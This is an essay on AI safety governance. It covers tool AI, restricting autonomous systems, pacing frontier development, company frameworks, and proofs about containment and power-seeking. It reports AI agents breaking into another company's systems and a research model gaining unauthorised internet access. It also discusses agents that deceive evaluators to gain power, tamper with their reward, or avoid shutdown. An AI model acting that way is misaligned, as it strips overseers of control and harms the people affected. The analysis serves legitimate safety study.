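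Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step, calculating the action that would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with the likely consequences and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the second. A tool that needed more data would display what to collect and why, instead of collecting it. Karnofsky thought such a tool could be as intelligent as anyone liked, and might help researchers learn how to build a safe agent.

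Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, conceded that the institute had not answered this argument in clear writing, and Yudkowsky then disputed the argument in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Karnofsky had already considered that people might build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals, and wrote that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Twelve years later, Cohen and colleagues proposed something similar in *Science*.

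In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute questioned the same assumption in another way. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, an idea known as comprehensive AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, takes a document, uses a fixed amount of computing and returns a translation within a minute, with no continuing project that someone could interrupt.

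Drexler did not want to limit how capable the whole collection of systems became. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he expected AI to automate nearly all human tasks piece by piece, including the fairly narrow technical tasks that make up AI research. Agents would be one product among many, and progress would not depend on them. The American superintelligence bill's clause on automated AI research would forbid much of this.

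Both proposals were partly forecasts. Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, because nearly all existing software worked that way. This held up fairly well for some years, and the first popular language models mostly answered questions. Companies then let the models use other software and sold them as agents, because customers wanted them to do work as well as explain it. So tools and services may be feasible, but developers probably won't limit themselves to building those unless somebody forces them to.

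### Restricting the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, would allow each of three worrying properties on its own but make it very hard to combine them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he names them as autonomy (acting without much human oversight), generality (handling a wide range of tasks and learning new ones) and intelligence (matching human experts). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in this sense but narrow, and it takes no actions. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems like these, and that the gravest danger comes from systems strong in all three.

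The proposed rules get stricter as a system combines more of the properties. A "safety case" here is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
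| Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, plus a kill switch nobody can remove |
| Over the computing limits | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The computing limits are $10^{27}$ operations for training and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running the system. Only an international agreement could lift them. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm their systems caused even if they had not been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

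The rule bans the combination outright only if the system exceeds the computing limits. Below those limits, a developer could still build it by guaranteeing that the risk is bounded. But Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that nobody has even a theoretical method for making such a system reliably care about what people value. If no developer can offer the guarantee, the rule bans the combination in practice until one can.

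A system counts as "passive" under these rules only if its ability to act would remain very limited even after modest modification, so a capable model with its tools switched off would not qualify.

Aguirre's rules would probably cover more of today's products than the proposal by Cohen and colleagues in *Science*, which would forbid only planners capable enough to escape. Leading agents can now finish tasks that take a person about a week, so they look strong in autonomy as well as generality. Developers could still argue that these agents don't match experts across a broad range of tasks, and Hong's results would support that argument.

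### What restriction would keep and what it would lose

Supporters of restriction expect to keep most of what people want from AI. Aguirre argues that physics and medicine already have human researchers, so AI can give them better tools without replacing them. AlphaFold shows how much a narrow system can do for biology, and by Aguirre's figure it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. Any limit aimed at superintelligence would be far above that amount. Aguirre would also keep general models that answer questions, and closely controlled agents that work at human level.

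Restricted systems can still do harm. A narrow model with expert knowledge of viruses would be dangerous if misused, even if it never took an action, and Aguirre would regulate it more tightly for that reason. The restrictions are meant to prevent loss of control, so misuse needs separate rules.

The largest loss would be work that requires an AI to act unsupervised for a long time. An agent that ran a drug programme for five years, choosing experiments and ordering materials as results came in, would be illegal if it was capable enough. A tool could suggest each experiment, but people would have to approve and organise every one. Aguirre counts part of this loss as a gain, citing economic modelling by Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse once it takes over too much.

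Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that humanity can wait until somebody knows how to build more powerful systems safely, and that "almost everyone" would still enjoy the benefits then. This understates the harm of waiting. If a disease kills a million people a year and restriction delays the cure by ten years, ten million people who might have lived will die. Better tools would save some of them, but nobody knows how many, because nobody knows how much sooner an unrestricted agent would have found the cure.

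## The case for continuing under safeguards

Bans and restrictions both delay some cures, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that preventing the deaths caused by this delay could justify accepting a large risk. Most people who want to continue under safeguards focus instead on whether AI systems can be controlled. Some doubt that any class of AI systems will inevitably escape control. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, accept that loss of control is a serious danger but think developers can manage it by building more slowly.

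### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the doubters' case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" for technologies such as electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge of them. A company can improve a model in a month, but its customers take far longer to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic, which did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

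Narayanan and Kapoor focus less on how intelligent a system is than on how much power it has to change the world, because people decide how much power to give it. A bank, for instance, can cap an agent's payments, audit its transactions, and install a circuit breaker that cuts it off when its spending looks odd. If the bank does none of this and customers lose money, courts and regulators can punish it. Because many institutions share the work of control, one misaligned model does not defeat all their safeguards.

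Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to an old thought experiment in which an AI asked to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world to do it. They argue that no sensible company would give a system real power before it had proved itself on smaller jobs, and that a system that took instructions so literally would fail at those. This is a good answer to the paperclip story but a weaker one to Cohen's long-term planner, which would understand what its supervisors wanted and do the smaller jobs well to gain real power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, while Cohen expects tests to stop working once agents can recognise them.

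They favour policies that build resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over "nonproliferation", which limits who may build or hold powerful AI. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and leave AI in the hands of a few companies, where a single failure could do great damage. Better defences against hacking would help against both criminals and AI systems that nobody controlled. Resilience is a reasonable response to what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, but it would not help with strict loss of control, because it depends on people surviving to recover.

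In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI could escape human control within a few years. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do whatever people can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how soon to expect it.

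Narayanan and Kapoor's account looks weakest inside the AI companies. Hospitals adopt software slowly, but a developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers to adopt it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. If control fails while a model is used only inside the company, most of the institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on will have had no chance to act.

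### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean improving models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because nobody could have used the time well. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of such research, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk.

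The plan of September 2026 had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as some banks do with their supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

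In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei turned part of this into principles for legislation. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block a model's release, and even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Many people at rival companies share the concern. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, because each company is under intense pressure not to do so alone, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

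### What would make a developer stop

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei also believes that people can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is very close to a promise to abandon the technology if the evidence showed it to be uncontrollable. However, the statement does not specify what evidence would be enough, and the people who would have to be convinced are the ones building the technology.

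The leading companies also have frameworks that describe when they would hold a model back. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3 in February 2026. OpenAI last overhauled its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind released the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| Company | Trigger | Who decides | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
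| Anthropic | Its leaders judge the risk of catastrophe significant and believe the company is ahead of its rivals | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, under the board's oversight | Anthropic delays development |
| OpenAI | A model reaches the "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | Development halts until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
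| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level", for example in hacking or AI research | Internal governance bodies | The company adds safeguards and reviews a safety case before release, and in some cases before wide internal use |

None of these frameworks provides for permanent abandonment. Companies use them to judge whether each model has the safeguards it needs. A company could apply such a rule faithfully for years without considering whether any safeguards would be good enough for that kind of system. OpenAI's rule comes closest, since a halt would have no end if nobody could specify adequate safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides what is adequate.

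An OpenAI model has already reached the highest level in the company's framework. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical for hacking, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By 1 September, it was sure. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. By 11 September, demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The hacking level mainly measures what a model could do if misused, so OpenAI might respond differently to evidence about loss of control.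 Still, reaching the framework's highest level delayed Astra's release by weeks at most.

OpenAI has since proposed a stricter approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". Requiring a safety case reverses the burden of proof, because training would wait for evidence of safety instead of continuing until somebody finds evidence of danger, as it does under a capability trigger.

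Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", as they write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. This is closer to restriction than to abandonment. The limit would rise as people became more capable by working with better AI tools.

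### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has paused training twice. On 18 August it announced that it would stop some reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). The company was responding to the early evidence about Astra and to an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

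During the second pause, OpenAI also postponed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and no incident prompted the delay. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*.

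Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the pause and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

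Delaying one training run by six weeks may well lose Anthropic sales, but it would not delay dangerous capabilities by six weeks. The company's research continues in the meantime, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Dangerous capabilities would arrive six weeks later only if Anthropic stopped that research as well and its rivals did the same.

A waiting period could do more. As an experiment, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's model, that a 14-day wait after every frontier model would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay gained per day of waiting falls from about 2.6 days with the shorter wait to 2.1 with the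 longer one. Even if it fell no further, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting about 174 days after every model. The delay from Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would fall well short of the "extra year or two" that was supposed to make the difference.

These figures all come from one model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety work needs. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn to align superintelligence with high confidence, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

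Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to somebody driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström's view, the driver needs to stop, and Amodei is in effect offering to slow to 85. The comparison leaves out that Amodei wants to use the time to find out where the edge is. But researchers would have to learn that in the few months a waiting period might gain, and nobody has shown that they can.

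### Would a company ever find the evidence sufficient?

A developer that has promised to stop if the evidence is strong enough can always decide that it isn't. Experiments take place in artificial settings, and engineers can usually fix the particular fault behind an incident. The evidence against a whole class of systems will probably stay open to dispute for a long time, while stopping would reduce revenue immediately. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and concludes that the industry should not police itself.

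Competition would cause trouble even if every executive were honest. Suppose a company compares what it gains by continuing, $B$, with the loss if control fails, $L$. Let $p$ be the probability of that loss if everybody continues, and $r$ the share of the risk that disappears if this company alone stops. Stopping is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{B}{rL}.$$

If there is only one developer, $r$ is 1. If $B$ is 2 per cent of $L$, that developer should stop once $p$ exceeds 2 per cent. If there are instead five similar companies, and one company's exit removes a fifth of the risk, that company should continue until $p$ exceeds 10 per cent, with $B$ still 2 per cent of $L$. If its exit would remove only a fiftieth of the risk, the threshold rises to 100 per cent, and no evidence could justify stopping alone. An agreement under which all five stop together brings the threshold back to 2 per cent.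 This is the best argument for the July statement, whose signatories wanted governments to make joint action possible.

Companies have written this reasoning into their frameworks. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, although version 2 let it lower the required safeguards if a rival passed the same capability threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3 goes further and makes any delay depend on Anthropic being ahead. Kaplan told TIME that stopping training while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first say publicly that it is doing so and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

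The developers reply that a careful company does more good inside the race than outside it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may well spread easy improvements, such as publishing risk reports. It seems less likely to spread a decision to give up the product, since a company that did so would have few jobs to offer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that even the best practices in the industry are "woefully inadequate".

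The pauses are better evidence in the developers' favor, because they delayed the companies' own work. OpenAI stopped training its best models for eleven days, and Anthropic postponed a major run although no incident had forced it to. But each company paused to fix or improve something specific and expected to resume, and neither had to decide whether to give up a kind of system permanently.

A measurable limit would leave less to a company's judgement. Pachocki has suggested that developers agree on common limits that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter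 Z could be extremely capable but still have high perplexity on any ordinary text. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case.

Both companies also concede part of the objection by asking for outside constraints. Altman has talked to OpenAI's staff about a joint voluntary pause, though rivals may be hard to persuade. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by developers together with government measures that change their incentives. Amodei would go further and let the government block training, which would take the final decision away from the company that profits from it. Lifland supports giving the government that power but expects people to contest its decisions as well, because the science of assessing these risks is still too weak to settle them.

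## Whether a proof could show that a class of systems must escape control

A correct mathematical proof that a class of systems must escape control would be much harder for a company to dispute than evidence from an experiment or an incident. Some papers seem to offer such a proof. The best known is *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which argues that containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can work out.

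A proof about the limits of control could establish any of these claims:

- No test can judge every program. Whatever test somebody designs, it will give a wrong answer about some program, or never finish.
- Nobody can show that this particular system is safe, although it may in fact never do any harm.
- Every system of this class will escape. Anyone who builds one will eventually lose control of it.

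Only a proof that every system in a class will escape control would give the guarantee that abandonment is meant to address. People easily confuse this claim with two others, that no test can detect every unsafe system and that a particular system cannot be proved safe, because all three make AI sound uncontrollable. The other two can be true even if most systems stay under control, just as a hospital may have no test that detects every illness, and no way to prove that a particular patient is healthy, while most of its patients are well.

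### A perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem

Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. Turing proved that no program can always determine which. Suppose a program, Halt, could. Somebody could then use Halt to write another program, G, which takes the code of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G runs forever if the program stops, and stops if the program runs forever. When G is given its own code, it runs forever if Halt answers that G stops, and stops if Halt answers that G runs forever. Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

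Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to rule out a perfect test for harm. Let Harm be a test that always finishes and correctly reports whether a given program, running on given data, will harm people.

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, so that T can't affect the outside world. If T stops, HaltHarm then runs a routine that harms people.
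3. HaltHarm does harm if T stops on I, and does no harm if T runs forever.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops on I. This would work for every T and every I, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that every test gets some program wrong. Another test may judge that same program correctly. For example, HaltHarm is clearly dangerous if T prints "hello" and stops, and clearly harmless if T is a simple endless loop.

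Developers also don't need a test that is right about every program, because they could use a cautious one that rejects any program it can't verify as harmless. This test would never let a harmful program through, though it would reject many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues wouldn't count this as containment, because they define a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise. People who use the cautious test would still keep control, though they might lose a lot of useful software.

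Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program and might receive any input, but a laptop with enough memory can also run any program. They acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that these won't start a nuclear war, but they add that this confidence may not carry over to superintelligence. That worry is reasonable, but it comes from what a superintelligence might be able to do, and the halting problem doesn't strengthen it.

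The same construction works for good outcomes. If the last routine in HaltHarm cured a disease instead of harming people, the proof would show that no test can identify every program that cures a disease, but this would not mean that software can never help to cure one.

Rice's theorem, a more general result, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people may therefore be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. If such limits made safeguards unworkable, they would make a ban on superintelligence unworkable too, because inspectors could not identify every violation.

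Both policies remain possible because Rice's theorem has limits. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that the theorem concerns a single method for judging every program, so people may still be able to judge a particular one. The theorem also covers only what a program computes, not how it works. For example, anyone can count a machine's internal states. The theorem also doesn't cover what an inspector checks by reading an agent's discount factor from its design or counting the operations used in training.

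### Yampolskiy's broader case

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, combines results like these with arguments from many other fields. He complains that researchers work on controlling advanced AI without first showing that the problem has a solution, and concludes that it has none. He argues that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", which will never be 100 per cent safe.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping is not 100 per cent safe, but it will probably never escape. Yampolskiy replies that partial safety isn't enough when the danger is extinction. Whether it is enough depends on how small the chance of escape is, which the proofs don't establish.

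Yampolskiy also focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and grants that people can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. So even if his argument succeeds, it applies to a class of systems near the top of the range of capability, and someone would still have to find out how capable a system must be to belong to that class.

Yudkowsky wants to abandon superintelligence, but he does not claim that controlling it is impossible in theory. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky calls such a claim enormously strong, because it covers every possible design for a mind and a single counterexample would refute it. He says "impossible" can refer to a mathematical proof from stated assumptions or can mean "I can't see any way to do that", and he uses it only in the second sense. Not seeing a way to control a system may be a good reason not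 to build it, but a better idea could change that.

### Systems that nobody can show to be safe

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) comes closer to a result about particular systems. In its example, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. One rule is that a program must never "open the safe". The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the safe opens. But no checkable set of rules can certify all the programs that never open it, because a program that hasn't opened it yet might still do so at the next step.

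Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The program checks the even numbers in turn and opens the safe if it finds an exception. If the conjecture is true, the program never opens the safe. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so at present no gatekeeper can certify the program. Yet most mathematicians believe the conjecture and would therefore expect the safe to stay shut. People can thus expect a system to be safe even when they cannot show that it is.

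A proof that nobody could ever settle whether the program opens the safe would be good news, because it would mean that the safe stays shut forever. If the program ever opened the safe, a record of its run up to that moment would prove that it did. The same reasoning applies to any escape that would leave a clear record.

A time limit makes the problem solvable but doesn't help much. Suppose a checker could always tell, within a few minutes, whether a program would open the safe during its first hour. Somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the safe if the checker's answer is no, and does nothing if the answer is yes. The checker would be wrong about that program. To be right about every program, a checker must sometimes take almost the whole hour, so it is hardly faster than running the program and watching.

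Programs like this exist because somebody built them to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty is "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a capable agent that writes its own code to get the gatekeeper's approval.

### Building only from parts with proofs of safety

If nobody can check arbitrary programs, developers could build only programs they know how to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), which appeared in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Developers would start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. They could build infinitely many systems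 this way without needing a test that works for all programs.

Melo and colleagues also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. A neural network that produces one answer does a fixed amount of computing, so it always stops. An agent that calls the network repeatedly may run forever, but a counter could force it to stop. Once a system is sure to stop, a filter can check each output and replace any bad one with a harmless default.

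Melo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping makes it possible in principle to check whether a system is aligned, but doesn't make the system aligned, and that the check may take far too long. A network whose input is only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has roughly $10^{301}$ possible inputs. The filter avoids checking every input, but somebody has to write a rule that recognises bad outputs, which they admit is the main difficulty. For example, a purchase order for steel may look fine by itself but be one step in a harmful plan.

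In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that the proposal covers only one fixed system at a time. In this account, a general AI can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without limit. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next rewrite. Having another AI supervise it doesn't help, because any AI able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI. A system can be given a lasting safety certificate only if it has stopped changing what it does.

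This result, too, concerns a single algorithm that must work for every system and every rewrite. Developers could instead forbid any rewrite that doesn't come with its own proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses one such method, proof-carrying code, and argues that all methods of this kind sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. But people who favour restricted systems accept that sacrifice. If the theorem supports any policy, it supports limiting how systems can change themselves. It would take a further argument to show that nobody should build any version.

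### Results about how long a check takes

A safety check can be possible but take too long. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, proves that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose "no" answers are easy to confirm. One bad output is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but showing that it is safe may require ruling out a bad output on every possible input.

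Many results about how long such problems take assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The undecidability results of Alfonseca and colleagues, Pérez-Acle and Gumbau Mezquita do not depend on the hypothesis, because they hold however much time a computer has. Pérez-Acle's result about time limits does not depend on it either.

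Yao's proof of coNP-completeness doesn't use the hypothesis either. Yao adds that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe, but coNP-completeness alone doesn't imply that. The refuted hypothesis was the usual reason to expect exponential times for such problems. If P does not equal NP, which is still an open question, worst-case checking time must grow faster than any fixed power of the system's size, but not necessarily exponentially.

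Yao gives a separate argument for exponential time, based on hiding a catastrophic behaviour behind a cryptographic function. In this sketch, the behaviour appears on about half of all inputs, so a tester who tried 20 inputs at random would miss it about once in a million attempts. The example therefore doesn't show that unsafe systems are hard to detect.

Another of Yao's theorems would come much closer to guaranteeing failure. It assumes that safe systems have "measure zero", meaning that a random choice would have no chance of hitting one, and concludes that training will almost surely never reach one. Yao's own experiment counts against this assumption. Of 50,000 simple systems chosen at random, 186 (0.372 per cent) were below Yao's threshold for hazard. Such systems were rare, but developers don't choose systems at random.

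### Most goals favour staying switched on

Theorems about power-seeking are closer to what a guarantee of escape would need, because they concern what agents do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that for most goals, an ideal agent does better by keeping its options open. Shutdown removes all other options, so for most goals the agent does better by avoiding it.

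Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in any of nine other states. Each of the ten states has a different reward, and the agent picks the final state with the highest reward. If the rewards are shuffled at random, the highest lands on shutdown one time in ten, so the agent avoids shutdown in nine shuffles out of ten. With 999 other states, it avoids shutdown in 999 shuffles out of 1,000.

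Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across them. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent in the shutdown state gets one half on average, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states gets two-thirds.

The theorems assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent's policy is optimal for its reward, and that the options that remain after staying on include a copy of those that remain after shutting down. "Most" goals means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. People don't dispute the mathematics, but they do dispute whether real systems resemble optimal agents and whether we can learn anything about the goals that training produces by counting shuffles.

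Later work has relaxed some of these premises. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many agents that aren't optimal, and Krakovna and Kramar extended it in 2023 to agents that learn a goal in training and then face a new situation. But these results still describe tendencies across many possible goals. Turner has also argued that trained systems don't optimise reward, and *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

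Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that shuffling the values an agent assigns to outcomes reveals little about what the agent will do. If an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it shuts down. Most shuffles of those values would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. The shuffles matter only if training could easily have produced any of them.

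Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe shutdown. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Either developers can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict behaviour. I think this is the most damaging objection to reading the theorem as a forecast.

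A system could also seek some power without disempowering everyone. Thorstad would find money useful for many goals but cares too much about other people and the law to rob a bank for it. An AI system might be restrained by similar values, but Thorstad's evidence that it would be is thin. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o said no and gave good moral reasons, but a system that gives the right answer may still act differently.

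Even if every objection failed, the theorem would still cover only most goals. Developers who knew that 999 goals in 1,000 lead an agent to resist shutdown would try to train for one of the others. They might fail, but the theorem doesn't show that they must.

### Agents that take over their own reward

The 2022 argument by Cohen and colleagues concerns a particular design, so it comes closer to covering a whole class. But it depends on all five of its assumptions, which range from the agent's skill at forming hypotheses to its ability to beat people in a conflict. If each assumption independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be 59 per cent.

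The assumption that the agent wouldn't rule out tampering is doubtful. People can also contest the assumption that it would win a conflict, since the outcome depends on how capable the agent is and what defences people have. In an article carried by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude only that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

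The argument applies only to agents that meet its assumptions, so those assumptions show designers what they could try to change. Cohen and colleagues discuss agents that plan only a short way ahead, imitate people, or avoid risk, and they give their main worries about each kind. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that "avoid the assumptions of the paper".

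Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe one such design, an agent that learns to earn reward at least as well as a human mentor while asking for help less and less often. Given a formal assumption, they prove that the agent eventually learns, correctly, that intervening in the outside world will not affect its reward. It therefore has no incentive to shape that world. The agent would need far too much computing to run in practice. But if the assumption holds, it is a counterexample to the claim that every highly intelligent reinforcement learner would seek power over people.

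Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose another change in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. Their agent judges every plan by its current reward function, so it would see no benefit in rewriting that function to give itself the maximum score. This deals with an agent that would edit its own reward function, but it seems less helpful with the magic box, where the agent is unsure what it is being rewarded for.

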